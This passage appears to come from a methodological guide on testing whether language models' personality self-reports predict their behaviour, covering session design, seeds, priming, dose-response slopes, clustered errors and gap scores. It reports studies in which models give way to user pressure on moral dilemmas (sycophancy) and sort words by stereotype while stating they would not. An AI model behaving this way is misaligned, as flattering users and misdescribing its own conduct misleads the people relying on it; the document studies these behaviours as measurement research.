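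Results also depend on how far into the conversation each measurement comes after the trait prompt. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models held long conversations under personas of three intensities. Under the high-intensity personas, self-ratings rose by 0.20 from the sixth turn to the eighteenth, while observers' ratings of how strongly the model expressed the persona fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the prompt. If a questionnaire came at the start of such a conversation and a task at the end, the gap between self-report and behavior would be partly due to the length of the conversation.

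Self-reports can drift as well. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), the same persona's questionnaire scores varied little across 50 fresh conversations, with a typical spread of 2–4% of the average for five of six models. But over nine exchanges of neutral dialogue, the scores rose in four of five models.

### Matching two conversations

When the questionnaire and task run in separate conversations, each needs a fresh context. A new chat window may not provide one, because some chat products carry memories from one conversation to the next, and agents may retrieve notes from earlier work. The researcher should turn these features off and check the full text that the model receives. Both conversations should use the same trait prompt, word for word, and the same model version, general instructions and temperature.

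Researchers often match the seed too. A seed is the starting number for the generator that makes a model's random choices. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and these probabilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. The generator draws a number in that range, and the model outputs the token whose interval contains that number.

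Suppose the model picks a word by drawing a number between 0 and 1, where "Sydney" covers the range from 0 to 0.4 and "Canberra" covers the rest. A draw of 0.5 gives "Canberra". If a questionnaire earlier in the conversation extends the range for "Sydney" to 0.6, the same draw gives "Sydney". Fixing the seed keeps the draw the same, so with one-word answers any difference between two runs comes from the probabilities, not from luck. In longer replies this benefit soon disappears, because once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text and later draws apply to different choices.

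A seed also leaves much of what happens on a company's servers uncontrolled. Hosted services process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that such variation hardly matters for probabilities near 0 or 1 but is significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where a model undecided between Canberra and Sydney would be. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), even setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, doesn't guarantee identical runs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that OpenAI promises only "(mostly) consistent output" from its seed setting.

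Two conversations run with the same random seed cannot be treated as two sessions with the same individual, even if the seed works perfectly. A person in a generous mood during a questionnaire may still be in one during the task, but a shared seed does not carry a mood from one conversation to the other. If a researcher runs 30 questionnaires and 30 tasks separately under one trait prompt, nothing connects the seventh questionnaire with the seventh task, so the expected correlation across the 30 pairs is about zero for any model. Separate sessions can therefore show a link only across prompts or models. It makes sense to pair results by prompt wording, comparing the average self-rating under each wording with the average behavior in the task.

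### The experiment with 11 models

Kocielnik and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two designs. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on versions of Han and colleagues' card game, moral dilemmas, confidence questions and word sorting. Each model took either the BFI-44 or a set of TPB items before the task, in the same conversation or a separate one.

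The TPB items asked about a named strategy. For the card game, the model rated 13 statements about following "a loss-averse strategy" over the next 20 rounds, with three or four statements for each part of the theory. In another run, it rated the same statements about a gain-seeking strategy. For the dilemmas, the two strategies were independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers then scored how well the model's behaviour matched the strategy it had been asked about.

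To get variation within each model, they combined three general system prompts, three temperatures and three seeds. That makes 27 settings, or 54 observations per task with two strategies. They calculated a correlation for each model, then averaged the correlations.

When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with conduct at 0.22 in the card game, 0.47 on the dilemmas and 0.56 on the confidence questions. Adding the theory of planned behavior (TPB) measure that the researchers considered most relevant to each task gives an average correlation of 0.40 across the three tasks, not far below the 0.47 that Armitage and Conner found for people's intentions. Big Five scores did not predict conduct, with correlations of at most 0.07. On the word-sorting task, the correlation between TPB measures and conduct was strongly negative. The models' questionnaire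 answers expressed an intention to sort without bias, but their sorting followed stereotypes.

Results varied widely between models. With the questionnaire and task in the same session, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75 across the four tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53.

Separating the sessions affected some tasks more than others. The last two columns of the table show how closely questionnaire answers and behavior on the task each matched between the two designs.

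| Task and TPB measure | Link in same session | Link in separate sessions | Consistency of answers | Consistency of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Social bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy, mostly remained for honesty, and stayed inverted for the bias task. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive average across the four tasks, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B's average fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

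#### What the correlations measure

The same-session correlations are less like human correlations than they look. In the plots for the dilemmas, the confidence questions and the word sorting, each model's observations form two clusters, one per strategy, and the correlation comes mainly from the difference between the clusters. Within a cluster, a model's rating does little to predict what it will do next. The correlation of 0.41 in the Canberra example arose in the same way.

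To check for this, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted the rating of one strategy from the rating of the other in each setting, did the same for conduct, and correlated the two differences. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for the card game but fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy. The card game, originally the weakest of the three positive results, is therefore the best evidence that stated intentions follow conduct from setting to setting.

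In separate sessions, the task conversation doesn't mention either strategy, so the same conduct is in effect scored against both strategies. Suppose a model rates independent judgement 6 and deferring 3, and switches its answer on 20% of dilemmas. Its conduct fits independent judgement 80% of the time and deferring 20% of the time, so ratings and fit correlate strongly. If it switched on 80% instead, the correlation would be strongly negative. The separate-session correlation therefore mostly shows whether a model prefers the strategy it usually follows. An average of −0.07 can combine some models whose preference matches their conduct with others whose preference contradicts it.

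The comparison with the Big Five was also uneven. Only the TPB items named a strategy for the coming task, which gave the TPB answers a large source of variation that the Big Five answers lacked. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test that specificity. But changing the seed, temperature and system prompt barely moved the Big Five scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.21 on a 5-point scale. When the researchers repeated a setting in another session, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.01 to 0.10. Scores that vary so little and so randomly could not have predicted anything. The result therefore doesn't show that Big Five scores would fail to predict behavior if a prompt had set the trait at five levels.

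### Priming and common causes

Kocielnik and colleagues propose two sources for the links between a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior on the task. One is priming, in which the questionnaire stays in the conversation and changes what the model does. The other is a common cause in the model's training that shapes both its answers and its behavior. Only links from a common cause should remain when the questionnaire and task run in separate conversations.

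The consistency columns help to tell them apart. If the link vanishes, either the answers or the conduct must have changed between designs. The answers had little reason to change, because in the shared conversation the model completed the questionnaire before it saw the task. Their consistency therefore measures how repeatable they are. On sycophancy the answers were fairly repeatable, at 0.59, but conduct in one design was unrelated to conduct in the other. For Qwen3 235B, conduct in the two designs correlated at −0.96, an almost complete reversal.

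The average conduct shows how strong the priming was.

| What the model answered first | Dilemmas on which it switched | Cards it turned over, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Items on independent judgement, or on avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Items on deferring, or on seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five items | 17% | 13.2 |
| Nothing | 55% | 8.9 |

Asking models about independent judgement earlier in the same session removed sycophancy almost entirely. A researcher who tested only this way could have concluded that these models resist pressure, although without a questionnaire they switched on more than half the dilemmas on average. The Big Five items also had a large effect, even though they mention neither dilemmas nor cards. Even after questions about deferring to the user, models switched less often than they did with no questionnaire.

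In a graded battery, a questionnaire can therefore hide a trait's effect as well as inflate it. If a high-agreeableness prompt would normally raise switching from 40% to 70%, but the questionnaire pushes both rates to zero, the researcher will see no transfer.

It is less clear what in the questionnaire primed the model. The model may have acted to match its ratings, or it may have taken the questions as a hint about how to behave. The second seems more likely for sycophancy, because ratings of attitude differed between the two strategies by an average *d* of only 0.92, which can't easily account for a difference of 7.50 in conduct. Falsifying the ratings, as Sandhan and colleagues did, would test this directly. If a model switches more often after a fake 7 than after a fake 1, with the same questions, the ratings affect its conduct.

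The evidence for a common cause is weaker. The word sorting was almost perfectly consistent across the two designs (0.98), and models reliably answered that they would sort without bias. Two stable habits will produce the same correlation in any number of sessions, even if they come from unrelated parts of training. To show a common cause, a researcher would have to change the supposed cause and see both habits change.

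*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives reason to doubt that surviving links reflect anything particular to a model. It compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. When the questions included the test items, the pooled answers of other models predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answer did. A model's answers may therefore track how models in general behave. A trait prompt is a better-defined common cause of answers and behaviour, because the researcher can change it and leave everything else alone.

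### What the personas tested

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions, because seeds and temperatures don't give a model an identity. They kept the temperature at 0.2 and the seed at 42, so only the character varied.

The characters made self-reports more consistent. Answers from the two designs matched more closely in 75% of model-task combinations, and the correlation between sessions for openness rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the link between answers and behavior hardly improved. In separate sessions, it rose from −0.07 to 0.09 on sycophancy, barely changed in the card game (0.12 to 0.10) and on social bias (−0.66 to −0.63), and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 on honesty. No model that had lacked a positive link gained one, and the link weakened in the two models that had kept one, to 0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B.

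This shows that a consistent self-description doesn't guarantee matching behavior. It is much weaker evidence about trait prompts, because the characters were mostly defined by occupation and life situation, such as a TV set designer, a retired Saudi businessman and a boxer taking up Muay Thai. The researchers chose them from a pool of 500 so that their descriptions shared as few words as possible. This makes the characters different but doesn't rank them on any trait, so it is hard to say whether a set designer should turn over more cards than a boxer.

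The self-ratings confirm that the characters differed little on some traits. Agreeableness had a standard deviation of only 0.16 across the 30 characters on the 5-point scale. By contrast, the nine-level prompts that Serapio-García and colleagues wrote moved their strongest model's scores by an average of 3.67 points. Because agreeableness varied so little, the experiment could not show whether a large change would affect sycophancy.

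### Other limits of the study

Several of the conduct scores also varied too little, or in ways that are hard to interpret. When the questionnaire and task shared a session, the two honesty scores used only 13% and 23% of their possible ranges. After the items on independent judgement, 99.7% of the sycophancy scores were at the bottom of the scale. In the persona runs with separate sessions, every sycophancy score was at one end of the scale or the other. The more likely explanation is that each of the 1,650 scores covers a single dilemma, on which a model can only switch or not switch, though the researchers read the pattern as a sign of priming. One dilemma per score would give only five for each model and character, far fewer than the 52 the paper describes, so those rates may be noisy.

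The honesty result depends on a few models. In separate sessions, the average correlation was 0.53, but almost no model was close to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below.

Kocielnik and colleagues' treatment of the bias task is more questionable. They count it among the behaviours on which coherence survives, although the correlation is −0.66. They had included the task partly as a control that TPB items should fail to predict, and partly to look for an inversion that sometimes occurs in people who try to suppress a bias, so either no link or a negative one would have fitted their expectations. In people, stated and implicit bias usually have a weak positive correlation of about 0.15 to 0.25. A reliable negative link is still informative, but anyone who believed the models' questionnaire answers would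 have been wrong about how they sort.

The same choice affects their broader argument. They rank the tasks by how much the answers shifted between strategies relative to conduct, and this order exactly matches the order of the tasks by size of the separate-session link. But the orders match only because they ignore the minus sign on the bias task's link, which puts that task at the top. Even then, two orderings of four tasks would match by chance one time in 24.

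Finally, the questionnaire always came before the task. The study can't show how much a model's conduct changes what it says about itself afterwards.

### A recommended procedure

The main test should use separate sessions for the questionnaire and the task, with the same-session result measured for comparison. Conversations containing both can provide all the data if, for every level and wording of the trait prompt, half start with the questionnaire and half with the task. Whichever comes first can't be influenced by what follows, so it can be treated as if it had been run in a separate session.

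| Part of the conversation | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire given first | The say measure for the main test |
| Task given first | The do measure for the main test |
| Task given after the questionnaire | The effect of the questionnaire on conduct |
| Questionnaire given after the task | The effect of the task on self-ratings |

Running the questionnaire and task in one conversation only works if the opening instructions don't mention what comes second. Each conversation should contain only one dilemma or disputed fact, so that the model's reply to one can't affect its reply to another. With five trait levels, four wordings, two orders and 50 conversations per combination, the study needs 2,000 conversations. The researcher should mix the levels and orders over the same few days, in case the company changes the model, and should record the seeds but not treat each one as a different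 individual.

In the Canberra case, suppose that when the task comes first, the model gives way in 20 of 100 conversations at low agreeableness and 60 of 100 at high agreeableness. When the questionnaire comes first, it gives way in 5 and 85. The trait prompt alone makes a difference of 40 percentage points, which is the figure to report as transfer. Giving the questionnaire first doubles that difference to 80.

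If the order makes a difference, the researcher can help explain it by adding a third kind of conversation, which replaces the personality questionnaire with one of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as website layout. If the figures return to 20 and 60, the content of the personality items caused the difference. If they stay near 5 and 85, answering any questionnaire first has much the same effect.

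## Calculating how much of the trait carries over

After running a graded battery, the researcher has two sets of scores at each prompted level, one from the questionnaire and one from the task. In an invented example, prompts set one model's agreeableness to five different levels. At each level, the model answers a questionnaire in 60 conversations and does a task in 60 others. In the task, it receives 100 coins and decides how many to give to a stranger. The researcher predicted beforehand that a more agreeable model would give more.

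| Prompted level (invented data) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating, from 1 to 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Average gift, in coins | 38 | 41 | 42 | 45 | 49 |

Within a level, the standard deviation is 0.4 points for the self-ratings and 10 coins for the gifts. Both averages rise at every step, but the average self-rating moves across most of its scale while the average gift rises by only 11 coins in total.

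### Slopes and their ratio

The dose-response slope is the average change in a measure for each one-step rise in the prompted level. With five evenly spaced levels, a researcher can work it out by hand by multiplying the five averages by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, adding the results and dividing by 10:

self-ratings: (−3.2 − 2.4 + 0 + 4.1 + 9.4) / 10 = 0.79 points per level

gifts: (−76 − 41 + 0 + 45 + 98) / 10 = 2.6 coins per level

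The gift slope measures transfer. Because the researcher chose which conversations got which level, only the prompt or chance can explain it.

Self-ratings are measured in points and gifts in coins, so the researcher divides each slope by the standard deviation within a level to compare them. Self-ratings rise by 0.79/0.4 = 1.98 standard deviations per level and gifts by 2.6/10 = 0.26, so behaviour moves about 13% as far as self-report.

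That percentage depends on how much the self-ratings vary within a level. If their spread were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the ratio would drop below 7%, even though the averages and both raw slopes would be the same. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) lists inflated significance from low response variance among the field's common failures. Dividing each raw slope by the length of its scale avoids the problem. The self-ratings then move by 20% of their range per level and the gifts by 2.6%, which also gives a ratio of 13%, but only because both spreads happen to be a tenth of their scales. Researchers should report the raw slopes as well as the ratio and say what they divided by.

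Lowering the temperature to reduce noise distorts the measured effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it can also change the average score. Suppose a model gives way about Canberra with a probability of 0.45 at low agreeableness and 0.55 at high agreeableness. At a temperature of zero it would nearly always pick the likelier reply, so a difference of 10 percentage points would look like one of about 100. A rise from 0.10 to 0.40 would disappear, because giving way would be the less likely reply at both levels.

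Dividing one raw slope by the other gives 3.3 coins per point of self-rated agreeableness, but this doesn't show that a higher self-rating makes the model give more. Economists call this calculation an instrumental-variables estimate and use it when an experiment changes one thing in order to change another. It is valid only if the prompt affects gifts solely by changing the self-rating. That can't be true here, because the model never sees its self-rating in the conversations where it gives coins away.

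### Three correlations from one experiment

The same data give three different correlations between self-ratings and gifts.

| What the researcher correlates | Correlation | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The five pairs of level averages | 0.97 | Whether the two averages rise together across levels |
| All 300 pairs of single runs | About 0.32 | How well one self-rating predicts one gift if the level is unknown |
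| The 60 pairs within one level | 0 | Whether a self-rating adds anything once the level is known |

The last two values assume that self-ratings and gifts are unrelated within a level, as they should be when they come from separate conversations.

The first two differ only in how much noise they include. Across the five levels, the variance is 1.25 for the average self-ratings and 14 for the average gifts, and their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 4.08. The correlation of the averages is therefore 4.08/√(1.25 × 14), or 0.97. The correlation across single runs also includes the variance within each level, which is 0.16 for self-ratings and 100 for gifts, so it falls to 4.08/√(1.41 × 114), or 0.32.

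None of the three is a measure of transfer. If the average gifts had been 42.5, 42.8, 42.9, 43.2 and 43.6, the correlation of the averages would still be 0.97, even though the most agreeable prompt would have raised gifts by only about one coin. A correlation near 1 across five averages shows that gifts rose fairly evenly with the self-ratings, but it does not measure how much they rose.

The correlation across single runs depends on which levels the researcher includes. It would be 0.47 with only levels 1 and 5, and 0.14 with only levels 2, 3 and 4. The gift slope changes much less, from 2.75 coins per level in the first case to 2.0 in the second, and that change comes from slight unevenness in the averages rather than from the choice of range.

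If the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the correlation within each level would be worth calculating, because it would show whether runs with unusually high self-ratings for their level also had unusually large gifts. One way to test this is the Mundlak decomposition, which Kocielnik and colleagues used to check their correlations. It splits each score into its group's average and the run's distance from that average, then estimates a separate slope for each part. With the prompted levels as the groups, the invented data give a slope of 3.3 coins per point between levels and zero within them. An ordinary regression blends the two into a slope of 2.9, which could be mistaken for evidence that self-ratings predict gifts run by run.

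A researcher who tests many models without a trait prompt, as Contreras did with 25, can calculate a fourth correlation, which shows whether models that describe themselves as more deferential than others also behave more deferentially. This correlation could be zero even if every model responded strongly to a trait prompt, because a model's response to a prompt need not depend on how it ranks without one.

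#### Predicting the prompt from the behaviour

Han and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, predicting from a model's scores whether it had received a trait prompt or a default one. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one of two outcomes. This tests whether the scores can be used to identify the prompt, but the coefficients are a poor guide to how much each measure changed.

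In the invented data, the self-ratings at levels 1 and 5 are 7.75 standard deviations apart and the gifts are 1.1 apart, so behaviour moves 14% as far. If the scores at each level follow a bell curve, a logistic regression on standardised scores would give coefficients of about 31 for self-ratings and 1.3 for gifts. Anyone who compared those coefficients would think behaviour had moved 4% as far. The coefficient for self-ratings is so large because the ratings at the two levels hardly overlap, and in a real sample the regression would probably not converge. Han and colleagues also used six trait scores together to detect the prompt from self-reports but only one score to detect it from behaviour. A regression that predicts behaviour from the prompt avoids both problems.

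### What counts as one observation

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would reach with unlimited data. With 60 runs per level, each average gift has a standard error of 10/√60 = 1.29 coins, and the slope has a standard error of 1.29/√10 = 0.41. The slope of 2.6 is therefore 6.4 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually call anything beyond about 2 statistically significant, so this result looks very strong.

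But it assumes that the 60 runs are 60 independent pieces of evidence about a level of agreeableness. Suppose they come from three wordings of the prompt, with 20 runs each. Some wordings of "moderately agreeable" will produce larger gifts than others, and further runs of one wording can't reveal that. If the average gifts under different wordings of the same level have a standard deviation of 4 coins, on top of the spread of 10 between runs, the standard error of the slope is

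√[(4²/3 + 10²/60)/10] = 0.84

and the slope is only 3.1 standard errors from zero. The estimate hasn't changed, but the evidence for it is about half as strong as it seemed.

Counting dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using the level at which the experimental conditions are drawn afresh as the unit of analysis. If the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about agreeableness rather than three particular sentences, that level in a graded battery is the wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar point about models. Repeated runs in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's possible replies, but they are not like replies from different people, so treating them as participants makes the sample look larger than it is.

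The size of the error varies. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related observations, on real test results. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 for RACE-H, another reading test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a case more typical of prompt research, with 195 outputs from 75 prompts. If outputs from the same prompt were identical, treating all 195 as independent would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.6. The paper's stated rule is to average within each prompt first, but it reports that a few of its own measurements did not follow this rule.

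More runs can't make up for too few wordings. With three wordings per level and unlimited runs of each, the gift slope would still be only 3.6 standard errors from zero. Six wordings with ten runs each use the same 60 conversations and would put the slope 3.9 standard errors from zero. Miller shows the same limit for test questions. In his example, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

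Confidence intervals also need to be wider when there are few wordings. The invented experiment has only 15, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors is too small. The *t*-distribution, which allows for this, gives a multiplier of 2.16 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 4.4 coins per level. Treating all 300 runs as independent would have given a narrower interval of 1.8 to 3.4. If the self-rating slope is taken as exact, behaviour moves between 4% and 22% as far as self-report, so quoting "13%" alone would suggest far too much precision.

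*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. The formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. They fail most obviously when every run gives the same result. If a model gives way in none of 20 conversations, the usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never would. A Wilson interval, which Kocielnik and colleagues used for their proportions, runs from 0 to 16%. Graded batteries often produce identical results across runs at the extreme levels, so researchers who use yes-or-no tasks need an interval of this kind.

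### Mixed models, and more than one model or task

When every wording has the same number of runs, the researcher can average the gifts for each wording and fit a line through the 15 averages. A mixed model does the same job when the numbers are uneven or the design is more complicated. For the invented data it would be

gift = *a* + *b* × level + *u* + *e*

where *b* is the slope, *u* is an adjustment shared by all runs of one wording, and *e* is the remaining variation from run to run. The program estimates how much *u* varies and widens the uncertainty about *b* accordingly. It also provides the share of the variation within a level that lies between wordings, called the intraclass correlation, which here is 16/116, or 14%. Lin recommends reporting this figure along with the number of clusters, so that readers can judge how much the repeated runs were worth.

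Mixed models need enough groups to estimate how much the groups vary. Han and colleagues gave each temperature and each general prompt its own adjustment when they modelled the links between default traits and behaviour, but they had only three of each. Three prompts give little information about how much prompts vary in general. With so few groups, Lin advises using bias-corrected methods or checking how much the result depends on the assumptions.

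If every level uses the same set of dilemmas or disputed facts, the researcher should compare the levels within each dilemma or fact. Some facts are easier to argue a model out of than others, and comparing within each fact removes that variation. Miller recommends this kind of pairing when two models answer the same questions. If the two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference without more data.

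A conclusion drawn from testing several models can be about those models or about models in general. Suppose five models have standardised gift slopes of 0.26, 0.05, 0.60, −0.10 and 0.34. With enough runs, these slopes and their average of 0.23 could be very precise for those five models. As an estimate for models in general, the average is much less certain, with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.57, because the slope varies so much between models. A mixed-effects model can account for this variation by letting each language model have its own slope.

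Published intervals don't always make clear whether they apply only to the models tested or also to new ones. Kocielnik and colleagues pooled correlations from 11 models using Fisher's *z*, a transformation that lets researchers average correlations and give more weight to the precise ones. The pooled correlation for same-session conversations was 0.25, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.28, although the individual models ranged from −0.53 to 0.75. The narrow interval applies to those 11 models and would be badly misleading as a forecast for a twelfth model. They also reported intervals based on resampling whole models. For the effect of personas on the sycophancy link, this widened the interval from 0.00–0.32 to −0.05–0.35, which left the direction of the effect in doubt.

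The same reasoning applies to tasks. The researcher can standardise each task's slope, reverse the sign where the trait predicts a lower score, and let the slope vary between tasks. The average slope then estimates transfer to similar tasks, and the variation shows how much transfer depends on the task. Researchers should also publish the separate slopes, since an average of 0.23 could come from a small effect in every task or a large effect in one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles clustered errors, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests in evaluation data.

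### Correcting for many tests

Five traits and ten tasks make 50 possible slopes. If no prompt had any effect, we would still expect about 2.5 of them to be significant at the 5% level, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one. The problem is worse with models because collecting new data costs little. *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that researchers can quickly try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the answers, which isn't possible with paid human participants.

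The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The gift slope has a *p*-value of about 0.008, meaning that a slope at least this far from zero would turn up about 0.8% of the time if the prompt had no effect. That is significant for a single test, but it wouldn't be if the gift task were one of ten, because the threshold would then be 0.005. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, while Bonferroni limits the chance of getting any. With ten tests, Benjamini-Hochberg would count the gift slope as significant as long as at least one other task had a smaller *p*-value.

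The correction only works if the *p*-values are right. A researcher who wrongly treated the 300 runs as independent would get a result so extreme that no reasonable correction could remove it. It's better to name one main slope for each trait before collecting data, correct across those slopes, and label everything else as exploratory.

Counting significant results can also help to interpret a large set of tests. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated 88 correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour in shared conversations. Three were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about four. Someone who published only those three could have presented them as a finding, although two were in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

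### Showing that a prompt has no effect

A non-significant slope doesn't show that a trait prompt leaves behaviour unchanged. Suppose the gift slope had been 0.4 coins per level, with the same standard error of 0.84. The 95% interval would run from −1.4 to 2.2, which includes zero but also an effect nearly as large as the 2.6 in the original example.

A researcher needs an equivalence test to claim that there is no effect large enough to matter. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest slope that would matter, say 1 coin per level in either direction, or 4 coins between the lowest and highest prompts. The researcher then tests whether the slope is above −1 and whether it is below 1, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and 1. For a slope of 0.4, the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.9, so the researcher can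 neither claim an effect nor rule out one that matters.

The invented design could not have passed. Its 90% interval extends about 1.5 coins on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit between −1 and 1 even if the estimate is exactly zero. The standard error has to be about 0.34 for an 80% chance of passing when the true slope is zero. That takes 18 wordings per level with 20 runs each, or 1,800 task conversations instead of 300. Researchers should do this calculation before the experiment, because a null result from a design that is too small is hard to use.

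The margin is a judgement, and a wide margin makes equivalence easy to claim. It helps to base the margin on a consequence, such as the smallest change in gifts that a user would notice, or on the movement in self-report. In the human experiments that Webb and Sheeran collected, behaviour moved a little over half as far as intentions did. If gifts in the invented data moved half as far as self-report, they would change by 9.9 coins per level, but the upper end of the original interval is 4.4. The researcher can therefore say that the prompt affected gifts, but that the effect was much smaller than that benchmark.

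A significant slope for self-report and a non-significant one for behaviour do not show that the two slopes differ. The self-report slope may be significant only because the questionnaire is less noisy than the behavioural measure. The researcher has to compare the standardised slopes directly and give an interval for their difference or ratio. A straightforward way to get this interval is to resample whole wordings with replacement many times.

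### Gap scores

Some benchmarks skip the slopes and measure how far apart a model's self-report and behaviour are. ActTraitBench, the set of scenarios that Yang and colleagues validated on people, scores what they call the knowledge-decision gap:

*G* = (1/*M*) Σₘ (1/5) Σᵢ (*K*ᵢₘ − *D*ᵢₘ)²

*K* is the questionnaire score for trait *i* in run *m*, *D* is the scenario score after quantile mapping puts it on the questionnaire's scale, and *M* is the number of runs (three). A gap of zero means the two scores always match.

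The invented data show what such a score misses. Converting the gifts to a 1-to-5 scale, where 0 coins is 1 and 100 coins is 5, gives the following squared differences between the averages.

| Prompted level | Self-rating | Gift, rescaled | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.52 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.64 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.68 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.80 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.96 | 3.03 |

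The model's behaviour hardly changes between level 2 and level 5, but its self-rating rises. The gap between the two scores is small at level 2 only because the rising self-rating passes the nearly constant behaviour score there. Judged by the gap, the model therefore seems very consistent at level 2 and very inconsistent at level 5.

A model that rated itself 3 and gave 50 coins at every level would have a gap of zero, the best possible score, even though the prompt had no effect. A model whose behaviour rose as fast as its self-ratings but stayed one point lower would have a gap of 1 at every level. That is close to the table's average of 1.18, but the trait would carry over completely in this model, compared with only 13% in the table. A gap score should therefore be reported with both slopes. The slopes show whether the prompt changed the model's self-ratings and its behaviour, and the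 gap shows how closely the two scores match.

Yang and colleagues found an example of the first case. Without a trait prompt, the gap was 0.445 for people, 0.189 for Qwen3-1.7B, and 1.541 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The small model appears more consistent than people, which Yang and colleagues rightly call an illusion. Its questionnaire scores were all between 3.00 and 3.17, so these barely described a personality, and its scenario scores were mostly fairly close to 3 too.

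The scores for each trait suggest that the large model has a bigger gap between self-report and behaviour because it gave more extreme, and more flattering, answers to the questionnaire. It rated itself 4.61 on both agreeableness and conscientiousness and 1.44 on neuroticism. Its scenario scores for all five traits were between 3.02 and 3.72. On average, those were 0.27 points from the midpoint, compared with 0.35 for the small model, so the two models behaved about equally neutrally. The paper interprets the large model's score more broadly, as a sign that behaviour matches self-report less closely as models grow.

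The human figure isn't a fair benchmark for either model because the human and model gaps come mostly from different sources. An average squared difference is the square of the average difference plus the variance of the differences around it. People's average questionnaire and scenario scores differed by at most 0.18 points on any trait, which contributes only about 0.014 to the human gap of 0.445. Nearly all of the rest must come from individuals whose behaviour was higher or lower than their self-report. The models ran three times at a temperature of zero, so they had little of that variation, and about 98% of the large model's gap comes from the average differences.

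The ranking of the two models reverses under trait prompts. Yang and colleagues asked each model to play a person high or low in each trait, with target scores of 4 and 2, and measured how far its behaviour fell from the target. The small model missed by 0.918 points on average, the worst of the 14 models they tested, and the large one by 0.319, the best. A model that stayed at 3 whatever the prompt would miss by exactly 1, so the small model probably moved very little, despite its excellent gap score. This measure does penalise a model for not moving, but it isn't a slope either, because it counts overshooting the same as falling short.

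The gap can also vary a lot between runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 0.749 over three runs, but 1.856 in the single run that served as the baseline for a later experiment. All of these runs used a temperature of zero, so repeated runs and an interval are needed even at that setting.

Finally, a change in the gap between self-report and behaviour doesn't show which score moved. When Yang and colleagues put the questionnaire and the scenarios in one conversation instead of separate ones, the average gap for seven models fell from 0.890 to 0.419, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.834 to 0.350. Behaviour may have shifted towards the self-report, or the self-report may have become less extreme. The average scores for each measure in both settings would show which happened. If the trait prompt were given at several levels, the slopes would also show this.

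## What experiments with prompted traits have found

In the best-known experiment on prompted traits, Han and colleagues found that prompts changed models' self-reports a lot but hardly changed their behaviour. They had already found that self-reports of default traits predicted behaviour poorly, and they wanted to know whether a prompt could change both together.

### Agreeable models and self-regulated models

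They prompted 12 instruction-tuned models to be agreeable, then measured their sycophancy on the moral dilemmas. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a separate experiment, they prompted the same models for self-regulation and measured risk-taking in the card game. They built the prompts from keywords for each trait, using three prompting strategies from earlier research, and compared the results with those under general-purpose instructions.

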